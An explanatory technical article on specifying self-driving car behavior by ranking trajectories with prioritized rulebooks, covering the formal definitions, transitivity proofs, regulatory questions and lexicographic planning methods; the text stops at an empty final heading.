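# Specifying AI behavior as rankings of outcomes rather than prescribed actions

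## What it means to specify behavior by ranking outcomes

A behavior specification describes what a system should do, precisely enough that someone can check the system against it. Most specifications prescribe which actions to take under which conditions. In a specification by ranking, the designer instead states which outcomes are better than others and requires the system to bring about an outcome that no available alternative beats. An outcome here means the full course of events in a run, including what the surroundings do, and is technically called a *trajectory*. Engineers of self-driving cars write such rankings by hand. Developers who train a system on human preferences derive the ranking from people's comparisons by fitting a reward model, a learned function that scores trajectories.

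The appeal of ranking outcomes is clearest where ordinary rules fail. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a car going too fast to stop before it hits an obstacle in its lane. It can avoid a collision only by swerving across a double solid line, which the traffic rules forbid. No other road user is near enough to affect the choice. Hardly anyone would want the car to stay in its lane. The difficulty is writing a specification that makes the car swerve here and also gives sensible answers in situations that nobody foresaw.

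### Prescribing the action

The rule "Keep to your side of a double line" gives the wrong answer here, and the natural fix is to add an exception, as British law does. *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* (2016) requires drivers to keep to their side of a double white line when the nearer line is continuous, but lists eight cases in which they may cross it, such as to enter adjacent premises, pass a stationary vehicle or a slow horse, obey a police officer, or avoid an accident. A 2020 amendment for England extended the list by adding electric scooters on trial to the slow cycles that drivers may cross the line to pass.

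The list settles the double-line case because it includes avoiding an accident, but each of its eight exceptions holds only if crossing is safe and necessary. Crossing is necessary when there is no acceptable way to avoid the accident while staying in the lane, and finding that out requires comparing the alternatives. The regulations can leave that comparison to a human driver, but a specification for a machine has to supply it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes a formal version for automated cars, with a base rule against crossing a solid line and a layer of exceptions. One exception permits crossing to bypass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". The exceptions allow a monitor to distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones, which is useful after an accident, but judging whether a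 crossing is cautious still requires a comparison.

*Safety of the Intended Driving Behavior Using Rulebooks* (Collin, Bilka and colleagues, 2021) gives the general argument against listing actions. A driving scenario is a sequence of scenes and actions over time, so the number of scenarios grows combinatorially with the things that can vary, even for a car that operates under tight restrictions. This makes it intractable to define the correct sequence of control actions for every scenario. (The paper bases this engineering judgment on the number of scenarios and doesn't prove a theorem about computational complexity.) People writing such a list can also miss some situations altogether, or write requirements that conflict in a combination they never examined. If-then requirements suit a component with one job, such as an airbag that must deploy in a moderate to severe crash, but they suit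 the whole driving task much less well.

Some engineers still defend specifying behavior scenario by scenario. *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (Salem, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) defines a behavior specification as a consistent set of requirements on the maneuvers a car may perform under stated conditions. Its running example is a pedestrian at a marked crossing, where the obvious requirement is to stop. The requirement is less clear if the pedestrian crosses a few meters outside the markings, because an adult would probably wait for the car to pass but a child might not. Salem and colleagues accept that developers can never fully define the operating conditions at design time, so they propose writing down every assumption so that somebody can find the gaps. This is an advantage over a general rule whose assumptions stay implicit,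 but developers still have to fill the gaps they find.

Driving on open roads keeps producing situations in which the posted rules do not settle what to do. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, issued a recall in November 2026 over trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct traffic by hand. The fault could lie in the cars' perception as easily as in a missing instruction.

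### Setting a condition on the trajectory

Instead of prescribing actions, a designer can also state a condition that the whole trajectory must meet. The usual language for this is temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators about time, such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). For example, the formula □(distance ≥ d) ∧ ◇(at goal) requires a car to always keep at least a distance d from an obstacle and to eventually reach its goal. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, call such combinations reach-avoid requirements and count them among the most common in the field. The designer doesn't have to list situations, because the formula applies to any trajectory.

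For the double-line case, the condition would be □(no collision) ∧ □(no crossing). Staying in the lane violates the first part and swerving violates the second, so both trajectories fail, and nothing in the formula makes hitting an obstacle worse than crossing a painted line. Deleting the second part would allow the swerve, but it would also allow driving on the wrong side of an empty road all day. Adding an exception for emergencies leads back to the list.

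Conflicts like this are common enough to matter. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a pedestrian walking into the lane of a car that cannot avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed all at once. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) considers a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80, so obeying the limit and matching the traffic may each raise the risk of an accident. Some temporal logics compute *how far* a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula, rather than only whether it does. Wongpiromsarn objects that these methods still combine all the requirements into a single formula, and so do not capture that some matter more than others.

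### Ranking the trajectories

A ranking can cover the double line with two rules. A trajectory with a less severe collision, or none, is better than one with a worse collision. Between trajectories equal in that respect, one that stays on its side of the line is better. The car should therefore swerve when it can't avoid the obstacle any other way, and keep to its lane on an empty road, without a written exception. Censi and colleagues get this result from a *rulebook*, a set of scored rules with priorities among them. They use "no concept of infeasibility". If every available trajectory is bad, the car can still meet the requirement by taking the least bad one.

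Collin and colleagues give an example in which one ranking produces different behavior depending on the width of the lane. Their simplified car must, in decreasing order of importance, keep clear of objects, stay in its lane, and reach its goal in zero time. A parked car stands ahead, and there are three candidate trajectories: stop behind it, drive straight past it too closely, or shift left around it. In a wide lane, shifting left ranks highest because the car keeps its clearance, stays in its lane, and makes progress. In a narrow lane, shifting left would cross the line, so stopping ranks highest, without anyone having written the rule "if the lane is too narrow, stop". No car can arrive in zero time, so every trajectory would fail that requirement if it were pass/fail, but it is still useful in a ranking because a trajectory that takes less time violates it less.

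### The vocabulary of rankings

The terms need some care, and one small set of trajectories is enough to define them all. Censi and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle on its route and has four options:

- *a*: stay in the lane and end up blocked by the obstacle;
- *b*: squeeze past inside the lane, closer to the obstacle than the desired clearance;
- *c*: cross the lane boundary and pass with enough clearance;
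- *d*: do the same as *c* by a longer path.

Suppose the designer ranks getting past above being stuck, whatever else happens, and prefers a shorter path when all else is equal. The designer has no view on whether keeping to the lane matters more than keeping clear.

A *ranking* is a relation ≽ on trajectories, where *x* ≽ *y* means that *x* is at least as good as *y*. *Strict* preference, *x* ≻ *y*, means that *x* ≽ *y* holds and *y* ≽ *x* does not. Here *c* ≻ *d*, *d* ≻ *a* and *b* ≻ *a*. The ranking is a *preorder* if it is reflexive (*x* ≽ *x* for every *x*) and transitive (if *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z*, then *x* ≽ *z*). With transitivity, *c* ≻ *d* and *d* ≻ *a* imply *c* ≻ *a*, so it doesn't have to be stated separately.

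Two trajectories *tie* when each is at least as good as the other. If the designer did not care about path length, *c* and *d* would tie. Two trajectories are *incomparable* when neither is at least as good as the other, as *b* is with both *c* and *d*. Incomparability is different from a tie. If *b* tied with both *c* and *d*, then *c* and *d* would have to tie by transitivity, but *c* is strictly better than *d*. In planning research outside driving, *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) also defines indifference and incomparability separately.

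Here, a *total order* is a preorder that compares every pair, and it may include ties. The designer could get one by deciding whether the lane or clearance matters more. Putting the lane first gives *b* ≻ *c* ≻ *d* ≻ *a*, and putting clearance first gives *c* ≻ *d* ≻ *b* ≻ *a*.

An available trajectory is *maximal* if no other available trajectory strictly beats it. Under the designer's original, partial ranking, both *b* and *c* are maximal, so a car that produces either one meets the specification. Whether a trajectory is maximal depends partly on which others are available. If something makes *c* impossible, *d* becomes maximal even though it is no better than before.

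Any preorder on a finite, nonempty set of trajectories has a maximal element, meaning a trajectory that no other strictly beats. If we start from any trajectory and keep moving to one that strictly beats the current one, transitivity prevents us from returning to an earlier trajectory. Because the set is finite, we must eventually stop, and we can only stop at a maximal trajectory. This is the precise sense in which there is always a least bad option. The guarantee no longer holds if the preferences form a cycle. It can also fail if the set is infinite. For example, if the aim is to stop as near as possible to a line without touching it, every stopping point is worse than one slightly nearer.

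A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks its next action. A car chooses its actions, but its trajectory also depends on its surroundings, which those actions can influence. Wongpiromsarn points out that a car that slows down near a crosswalk may make a pedestrian more likely to step out. Under uncertainty, a policy therefore produces a probability distribution over trajectories, and a ranking of trajectories alone does not determine how to compare two distributions.

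### What there is to verify

Calling a ranking a "verifiable" specification could mean that one can answer any of three separate questions:

1. Is the ranking coherent, that is, a preorder with no cycles of strict preference?
2. Does any available trajectory beat this one?
3. Does this policy do as well as the ranking allows in every situation?

Coherence is the easiest to establish. A program can check a finite table of comparisons for transitivity. Rulebooks don't need this check, because Censi and colleagues proved that any rulebook induces a preorder on trajectories, whatever scores its rules assign. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) still relies on that theorem. Rankings that developers collect from people are not guaranteed to be transitive.

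Judging a trajectory by a ranking requires comparing it with the alternatives. Sogokon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a grid of cells by the shortest route. A recording of one run shows whether the robot arrived, but not whether its route was the shortest, because that depends on the routes it did not take. Requirements of this sort are called hyperproperties. Xiao and colleagues turn the comparison into a test for cars. They compute how badly a given trajectory violates the prioritized rules, then search for a less violating one from the same starting point. The trajectory fails if they find one. A fail is reliable, at least within the model of the car, because anyone can inspect the better trajectory. A pass is less reliable because the search may have missed one. Xiao and colleagues warn that the test fails a car even for being very slightly worse than the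 best alternative, and they suggest adding a "provisional pass" category.

Comparing policies involves probability. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (2022) extends the idea of a maximal element from trajectories to distributions by calling a policy preferred if no other policy dominates it. The words "in every situation" are harder to handle, because whoever checks the car must now enumerate the situations that the ranking's author did not have to list. Manas and colleagues note that model checking, an automatic search through the states of a formal model, can cover all combinations within set bounds, but that the number of states explodes. The trade still seems worthwhile, because a car following a list of prescribed actions has no instruction for a situation the list omits, while a requirement still applies in situations the tests omit, even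 though there is no evidence that the car meets it there.

No proof settles the fourth question, whether the ranking is what people want. Sogokon and colleagues discuss a project that checked an unmanned aircraft's control system against a few passages of the British Rules of the Air. They point out that the result depends on the formal statement matching the intended meaning of the text, and on the model matching the aircraft. Whoever writes a ranking must also get the priorities right. In the example of the parked car in the narrow lane, the ranking is coherent and stopping is the best of the three candidates. A policy that stops there every time does exactly what the ranking requires, but it leaves the car waiting behind the parked vehicle forever. Collin and colleagues call this a logical consequence of the specification and advise developers who dislike it to change the ranking or its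 measures, for instance by letting the car pass closer when it drives slowly. British law, by contrast, lets a driver cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle when that is safe and necessary. Censi and colleagues think regulators, rather than engineers, should set such priorities after public debate, at least where safety and liability are at stake.

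## Rulebooks: ranking trajectories by prioritized rules

A car has infinitely many possible trajectories, so nobody can rank them by comparing every pair. A rulebook ranks them using a list of rules, a way to score violations of each rule, and a statement of which rules take priority over which. Censi and colleagues developed the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and used it to specify how the company's cars should behave. They say their published examples are simplified and are not the exact specification used for the cars.

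### Scoring violations

A *rule* is a function *r* that gives each trajectory *x* a number *r*(*x*) of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a larger number means a worse violation. Because a trajectory includes the movements of everyone on the road, a rule can concern what happens to a pedestrian as well as what the car does. Collin and colleagues add that a third party should be able to observe whatever a rule measures, so that a finished drive's score doesn't depend on what the car's sensors detected.

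A rule for a speed limit of 45 km/h could score a trajectory 0 if the car always stays below the limit and 1 otherwise. But if the car has to exceed the limit briefly for a more important reason, it then has no incentive to slow down again, because every speeding trajectory scores 1. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time the car spends above the limit. This gives the car an incentive to slow down, but it counts two seconds at 120 km/h as a smaller violation than three seconds at 46 km/h. They also suggest multiplying the time by how far the car's highest speed on the trajectory exceeds the limit. The two seconds at 120 km/h then score 150, and the three seconds at 46 km/h score 3.

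The degree of a violation matters most in collisions. A rule that only forbids hitting people gives no guidance once a car can no longer avoid hitting someone. Censi and colleagues instead score the violation by the kinetic energy the car transfers to human bodies. A car that follows this rule avoids the collision if it can, and otherwise slows down as much as possible before impact.

Rules can cover comfort and path length as well as legal requirements. A designer can write a rule's score as a formula or fit it to data.

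### From priorities to a ranking

A *rulebook* is a finite set of rules with a preorder that sets their priority. One rule may rank strictly above another, two rules may rank equally, or the designer may leave their order unspecified. In Wongpiromsarn's examples, avoiding collisions ranks above using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable surface might rank equally with respecting lane direction, and the safety of property and the safety of animals might have no specified order.

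The priorities on rules induce a ranking of trajectories:

> *x* ≽ *y* if, for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a strictly higher rule *r′* with *r′*(*x*) < *r′*(*y*).

*x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, it does better on some strictly more important rule. Even a small advantage on one rule outweighs worse scores on any number of rules below it. If the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, the first rule on which the two scores differ decides the comparison, just as the first differing letter decides alphabetical order. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic* order.

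Two trajectories tie only if they have the same score on every rule. Suppose *x* does better on one of two equally ranked rules, *y* does better on the other, and the trajectories score the same on every other rule. Then *x* and *y* are incomparable, because the definition counts only *strictly* higher rules. They would also be incomparable if the designer had left the order of the two rules open, but equal rank lets the designer merge the rules later.

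### Why the ranking is transitive

Censi and colleagues prove that this definition gives a transitive relation. If *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *z*, then every weakness of *x* against *z* is made up for, so *x* ≽ *z*. This isn't obvious, because the rules that make up for the weaknesses of *x* against *y* may not be the ones that make up for the weaknesses of *y* against *z*.

Let *r* be any rule on which *x* is worse than *z*. Since *x* and *z* have different scores on *r*, *y*'s score must differ from at least one of theirs. Suppose it differs from *x*'s; the other case is analogous.

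1. Find a rule on which *x* beats *y*, either *r* itself or a strictly higher one. If *x* beats *y* on *r*, use *r*. If *x* is worse than *y* on *r*, then *x* ≽ *y* guarantees a suitable rule higher up.
2. Compare *y* with *z* on the rule just found. If *y* is at least as good as *z* there, then *x* beats *z* there, and the search ends.
3. Otherwise *y* is worse than *z* on that rule, so *y* ≽ *z* guarantees a strictly higher rule on which *y* beats *z*. If *x* is at least as good as *y* on this higher rule, then *x* beats *z* on it, and the search ends.
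4. Otherwise *x* is worse than *y* on it, so *x* ≽ *y* guarantees a still higher rule on which *x* beats *y*. Return to step 2 with that rule.

Each new rule is strictly higher than the one before, so no rule comes up twice. Since the rulebook is finite, the search must end, and it can end only at a rule on which *x* is better than *z*. That rule can't be *r*, because *x* is worse than *z* on *r*. It must therefore be strictly higher than *r*, which is what *x* ≽ *z* requires.

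The proof needs finiteness only to guarantee that the process of moving to higher-priority rules ends. With infinitely many rules, it may never end, and transitivity can fail. Suppose the rules are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, in increasing priority, and higher scores are worse. Let *x*, *y* and *z* score 2, 0 and 1 on every odd-numbered rule, and 1, 2 and 0 on every even-numbered rule. Wherever *x* is worse than *y*, it is better on the next rule up, so *x* ≽ *y*. Likewise, *y* ≽ *z*. But *x* is worse than *z* on every rule, so *x* ≽ *z* is false.

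### Four ways to deal with an obstacle

The car that meets an obstacle on its route shows how a rulebook can leave a pair of trajectories open. Censi and colleagues give its four trajectories these scores:

| Rule | *a*: stay behind the obstacle | *b*: squeeze past inside the lane | *c*: cross the lane boundary | *d*: cross it, longer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
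| Clearance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second shortest | third shortest | longest |

Blockage is the highest rule and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance come in between, with no order between them.

Every other trajectory beats *a*. Trajectory *b* is worse than *a* only on path length, and it is better on blockage, which ranks above path length. Trajectories *c* and *d* are worse than *a* on both path length and lane keeping, but they are better on blockage, which outranks both. No rule ranks above blockage, so nothing can make up for the blockage in *a*. The scores of *c* and *d* differ only on path length, and *c* is shorter, so *c* ≻ *d*.

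Trajectories *b* and *c* are incomparable. Trajectory *b* is worse on clearance. The only rule above clearance is blockage, on which both score 0, so *b* has no better score on a higher rule to make up for it, and *b* ≽ *c* fails. Trajectory *c* is worse on lane keeping, and again only blockage is higher, so *c* ≽ *b* fails too. The shorter path of *b* doesn't change this, since path length is the lowest rule. The same argument applies to *b* and *d*.

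The designer can complete the ranking by ordering the two middle rules, clearance and lane keeping. If clearance ranks higher, *c* and *d* both beat *b* despite the lane crossing. If lane keeping ranks higher, *b* beats both despite its smaller clearance.

Censi and colleagues planned paths for a Renault Zoe test car under both orderings. Instead of scoring clearance as 0 or 1, they measured how far the car fell short of the desired gap. With lane keeping first, the planned path kept the whole car inside its lane but passed a stationary vehicle too closely. With clearance first, the path crossed the lane boundary and left enough room.

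### Refining a rulebook

Censi and colleagues envision a base rulebook that applies everywhere, to which each country or region adds its own rules and priorities. At nuTonomy, developers kept resolving open questions until they had a total order, which the planning software then used. This only works if later additions preserve earlier decisions, and three operations meet that condition.

The first is to **add a priority** between existing rules, as in the example of lane keeping and clearance. Any rule that was strictly higher than another stays strictly higher, so a better score on the higher rule still makes up for a worse score on the lower one. A strict preference can't turn into a tie, because a tie requires equal scores on every rule.

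The second is to **merge rules of equal rank** into one. The merged score must rise whenever either of the original scores rises. A sum with positive weights meets this condition. The larger of the two scores does not, because it would be 1 both for a trajectory with scores 1 and 0 and for one with scores 1 and 1, even though the first is strictly better.

Merging rules determines how they trade off against each other. Suppose the designer gives lane keeping and clearance equal rank and adds up their scores. Trajectories *b*, *c* and *d* then all score 1, and path length breaks the tie in favor of *b*. If the designer doubles the weight on clearance, *b* scores 2 and drops below *c* and *d*. In a planning experiment by Censi and colleagues, changing the weight on turning within a merged rule similarly changed the car's path for a lane change near an intersection.

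The third is to **add a rule at the bottom**, strictly below all the others. If *x* ≻ *y*, then *x* already does better than *y* on some existing rule. That rule has higher priority than the new one, so *x* is still preferred even if it does worse on the new rule. But two trajectories with equal scores on all the old rules stop being tied if the new rule scores them differently.

Censi and colleagues prove that all three operations keep every strict preference of the original rulebook. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* adds that a designer can always refine a rulebook until its rules form a total order, and that an optimal choice under the refined rulebook is also optimal under the original. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) requires such an order from the start. It groups rules of equal priority into classes and ranks the classes, so any two rules can be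 compared.

Adding a rule at the top can reverse the ranking. Suppose trajectories *c* and *d* pass through a bicycle lane, and a new highest rule forbids entering one. The original rulebook had *c* ≻ *a*. The new one has *a* ≻ *c*, because *c* breaks the highest rule, which outweighs the blockage in *a*. If there is no room to squeeze past the obstacle, a car that used to go around it will now wait behind it.

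Adding a rule alongside existing ones is less drastic but can still remove existing preferences. If the designer adds a rule about smooth steering without ranking it against path length, and *d* is smoother than *c*, the old preference for *c* over *d* disappears. The designer can then give the two rules equal rank and merge them with a large weight on smoothness, which makes *d* strictly better than *c*. The equal ranking and the merge are both permitted refinements, but the result contradicts the original rulebook.

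This makes the theorem less useful for regional additions. A local rule about giving way to trams presumably belongs above passenger comfort. If the base rulebook already includes comfort, the new rule has to go in the middle, where the theorem doesn't apply. Preferences already settled by rules above the tram rule still hold, but developers would have to recheck the rest. It therefore makes sense to write a rulebook from the top down.

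### When every option is bad

A rulebook never makes a situation infeasible, but its rules can still be binding. Wongpiromsarn proves that if some trajectory stays within the accepted level of risk on every rule, then the optimal trajectories are exactly those that do so. Similarly, a group of rules that all rank above the rest of the book acts as a hard constraint if the car can comply with the whole group, because any trajectory that violates part of it loses to one that complies, whatever happens on the lower rules. If the car can't comply with the whole group, the ranking still limits how badly it violates those rules.

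When there are infinitely many options, there may be no best one. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* proves that a best option exists if the set of options is closed and bounded and the measured risks vary continuously. A pass/fail score doesn't meet the continuity condition because it jumps. This hardly matters in practice, since a planner that chooses from a finite list of candidates always has a best one.

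A more practical worry is that some option always meets the specification, so checking compliance can't reveal that the situation itself is unacceptable. A car that repeatedly ends up with only terrible choices, and picks the least terrible each time, follows its rulebook perfectly. Collin and colleagues address this with a separate pass mark. In their three-rule example, the car could fail a test whenever it breaks either of the top two rules, even if it chose the best trajectory available.

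The verdict also depends on when the comparison starts. A car going too fast to stop before an obstacle may take the best trajectory still available from that moment. If the comparison starts a few seconds earlier, the alternatives include slowing down in time, and the same drive looks much worse.

### Who writes the top of the book

Censi and colleagues propose that regulators set the priorities on safety and liability, which would leave manufacturers to choose the rest. Aptiv's promotional page *Structured AI and Rulebooks* makes the same proposal, leaving "driving style" to each company. The theorem about adding rules at the bottom supports this division. If a manufacturer puts all its own rules below the official ones, every strict preference that follows from the official rules survives.

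Public bodies have taken some steps in this direction. Singapore Standards' *TR 68-1:2021* (2021), a technical reference on the behavior of autonomous vehicles, proposes developing a set of rules, which it also calls "the rulebook", to apply when driving rules conflict. A 2022 European Union regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires them to give the highest priority to protecting human life. If some risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by their personal characteristics. It also must not put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside.

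These European requirements set priorities in words, without violation scores. A rulebook needs both, and the choice of score can decide what the car does. Censi and colleagues demonstrate this with a planning experiment in which two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 meters ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly toward it. The car is traveling at 9.5 meters per second and would need about 13 meters to stop at the permitted braking rate. Under a single collision rule that scores impact speed, the best trajectory swerves into the opposite lane and hits the vehicle there, because the longer path leaves more distance for braking. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault priority over avoiding those that a third party causes. With this change, the best trajectory stays in the lane and hits the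 vehicle driving against traffic, even though the impact speed is higher.

Both rulebooks put avoiding collisions at the top. A regulator who required only that would leave open whether the car should accept a harder impact to avoid blame. The second rulebook seems hard to reconcile with the European requirement whenever the harder impact puts lives at greater risk.

The theorem also doesn't protect everything a regulator may care about. The ban on weighing personal characteristics means that two outcomes that differ only in the victim's age, for example, have to tie. A manufacturer can break such ties by adding a rule at the bottom, so the regulator would also have to restrict what the lower rules may measure. The requirement about people inside and outside the vehicle forbids putting the passengers first. If the official rulebook contained one rule for each group and left their order open,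 a manufacturer who put the passengers first would violate the regulation, even though adding a priority is a permitted refinement.

Writing a rulebook also requires agreement on many rules and priorities. In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, for driving in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rules for rare cases, such as not scaring farm animals. They consider every priority open to discussion except human safety at the top. Collin and colleagues consider the method's main limitation to be the time and resources needed to reach an acceptable rulebook.

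Salem and colleagues also object that Censi and colleagues don't explain how to select a rulebook for a given situation. This may not be a serious problem within one area, since a rulebook is meant to cover every scenario with the same priorities. But a car that crosses into another jurisdiction needs some way to determine which rulebook applies.

### Learning the lower rules

Censi and colleagues recommend learning some rules from data, so that cars can adapt to the local driving culture. One candidate is the minimum distance the clearance rule requires between the car and an obstacle. They argue that the car can adapt "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data", because the safety rules keep the highest priority.

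Part of this claim follows from the mathematics. If the safety rules rank *x* strictly above *y*, no lower-priority rule can reverse that, wherever its scores come from. Someone who controlled all the data behind a comfort rule could not make the ranking favor hitting a pedestrian over braking hard, as long as the safety rules score both trajectories correctly.

But the safety rules have to score the two trajectories differently. Suppose the only safety rule scores the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that passes a parked vehicle at 10 centimeters and one that passes at a meter and a half both score zero, because neither hits anyone. The lower-priority rules then decide between them. If the designer leaves the minimum clearance to be learned, and the training data come from drivers who pass very closely or from an attacker, the learned distance may shrink until squeezing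 past the obstacle no longer violates the clearance rule. In the example with four trajectories, *b* would then be at least as good as *c* on every rule and better on lane keeping. The car would prefer *b* even though it is more dangerous, since someone in the parked vehicle could open a door.

The safety rules would therefore have to score near misses as well as actual harm. Collin and colleagues do something like this: they rank clearance highest of their three rules because violating it is directly related to the probability of a collision. But their top safety rule then includes the minimum distance, so learning that distance from data would lose the protection that Censi and colleagues describe.

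The claim also assumes that the car knows the scores when it has to choose. As Wongpiromsarn points out, the original rulebooks evaluate a trajectory only once everyone's movements are known. A car on the road has to predict those movements, often with a model that was itself trained on data. If the model fails to predict that a pedestrian will step out, the car computes a harm score of zero for a trajectory that will hit the pedestrian. Bad training data can therefore make the scores under the highest rule wrong, even though the rules haven't changed. Collin and colleagues avoid the issue by specifying the car's behavior under perfect information. Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware version replaces the known outcome with a probability distribution, which someone still has to supply.

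Strict priority also magnifies the effect of small errors in the highest-priority rules. If noise in the predictions makes one trajectory look very slightly safer than another, that difference overrides every lower rule, including those about traffic law. Wongpiromsarn addresses this by giving each rule a threshold and treating all risks below it as equally acceptable. This keeps the car from pursuing meaningless improvements in safety and allows lower rules to affect its choice. But if a threshold is too high, trajectories that differ meaningfully in danger are treated as tied, and the choice between them may then depend on the learned rules.

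## How planners choose a trajectory from a rulebook

A rulebook determines which of two trajectories is better, but a car also needs a program, called a *planner*, that finds a good trajectory in a fraction of a second. The planners in this section predict a single path for every other road user, treat that prediction as certain, and score each candidate trajectory against it. They also need a total order, so a designer with a partial rulebook has to refine it first.

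### One rule at a time

The most direct method follows the definition of the ranking. The planner finds the lowest violation score that any available trajectory achieves on the top rule and discards every trajectory that scores higher. It then does the same with the second rule among the remaining trajectories, and continues down the list. This method is called *preemptive* lexicographic optimization. Researchers use the term *minimum-violation planning* when no trajectory can satisfy all the rules.

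Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, give an example in which a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. The rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions, to make progress and to stay in the lane. Five candidate trajectories have these violation scores:

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane |
|---|---|---|---|
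| *P*: pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Q*: pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *R*: make the most progress, without returning | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| *S*: stay in the lane and make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| *T*: stay in the lane and collide | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The lowest collision score is 0, which eliminates *T*. Among the other four, the lowest progress score is 1, which eliminates *S*, even though *S* is the only one left that never leaves the lane. The planner then compares *P*, *Q* and *R* on the lane rule and chooses *P*.

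*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes a search for the trajectory that satisfies the most important parts of a temporal-logic specification when no trajectory satisfies all of it. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) presents a version that builds trajectories by random sampling. The algorithm ran on an autonomous golf cart, which overtook a stalled vehicle and returned to its lane.

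When there are infinitely many trajectories, the planner can't discard them one by one, so it has to solve an optimization problem for each rule and add the result as a constraint on the next problem. With twelve rules, it has to solve twelve problems, each more constrained than the last, every time the car needs a new plan, which is several times a second. This is why people keep trying to replace the sequence with a single optimization.

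### One weighted sum

The obvious candidate is to multiply each score by a weight, add up the results and minimize the total. On a finite set of trajectories this can reproduce the priority order exactly. Let δᵢ be the smallest nonzero difference between any two trajectories' scores on rule *i*, and let Rⱼ be the largest difference on rule *j*. It is enough that, for every rule *i*,

> wᵢ δᵢ > the sum of wⱼ Rⱼ over all rules *j* below *i*.

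If two trajectories first differ on rule *i*, that rule lowers the better one's total by at least the left-hand side, relative to the other's. The lower-ranked rules together raise it by at most the right-hand side, so the better trajectory has the lower total.

In the example, Halder and colleagues allow collision scores of 0 or 1, progress scores from 0 to 6 and lane scores from 0 to 3. Weights of 32, 4 and 1 meet the condition. The lane rule can add at most 3, less than the 4 added by one point on the progress score. The two lower rules together can add at most 27, less than the 32 added by a collision. The totals for *P* to *T* are 5, 6, 7, 20 and 48, in the right order. In binary, each total is the three scores written side by side, with one bit for collision, three for progress and two for the lane.

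Equal weights would also pick *P* in this scene, with a total of 2, but they could fail in another. *S* and *T* would both total 5, so if oncoming traffic made *P*, *Q* and *R* impossible, the totals would give the planner no basis for avoiding the collision.

*Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung et al., 2022) applies the same idea to rules that a trajectory either passes or fails. Passing the lowest rule earns a reward of *a*, passing the next one up earns *a*², and so on, with *a* slightly above 2. A small extra term, the average margin by which the trajectory meets or misses the rules, breaks ties. Each reward exceeds the sum of all those below it by enough that this term can't override the ranking of the rules. The planner scores 7,776 rough trajectories, each a sequence of five choices among six combinations of acceleration and steering,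 then improves the best one by small adjustments. A plan takes about 0.1 seconds. In simulation, a car facing a stationary vehicle changed lanes when there was a gap, used the shoulder when there wasn't, and stopped when it was going slowly enough.

Pass/fail rules don't measure how severe a violation is. If every trajectory collides, they all fail the collision rule equally, so a hard collision that stays off the shoulder ranks above a gentle one that uses the shoulder.

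Scores that can take any value distinguish minor violations from severe ones, but a weighted sum of them can no longer reproduce strict priority. Suppose two rules have scores anywhere between 0 and 1. Trajectory *x* scores 0 on the top rule and 1 on the lower one, while *y* scores a tiny ε on the top rule and 0 on the lower one. Strict priority ranks *x* first, however small ε is. But the weighted totals are w₂ for *x* and w₁ε for *y*, so *y* has the lower total and ranks first whenever ε is smaller than w₂/w₁. Raising w₁ makes these mistakes smaller but never eliminates them, because there is no smallest difference on which to base the weights, as there would be in a finite set.

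A cleverer formula wouldn't help, because no real-valued function represents the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954, and Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) cite his result in *Lexicographic Descent*. Such a function would need a separate interval of the number line for each value of the top score, to hold all the values of the lower one. Each interval would contain a fraction that no other interval contains, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

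Debreu's result is about reproducing the whole order, but a planner only needs the best trajectory, which fixed weights can sometimes find. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) restates the well-known result that if all the scores and constraints are linear, weights that are successive powers of a large enough number give exactly the lexicographic optima. Roughly, this works because only the finitely many corners of the feasible region matter, so the problem is finite again. Driving problems are rarely linear, so the result usually doesn't apply to them.

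### Weights that change during the search

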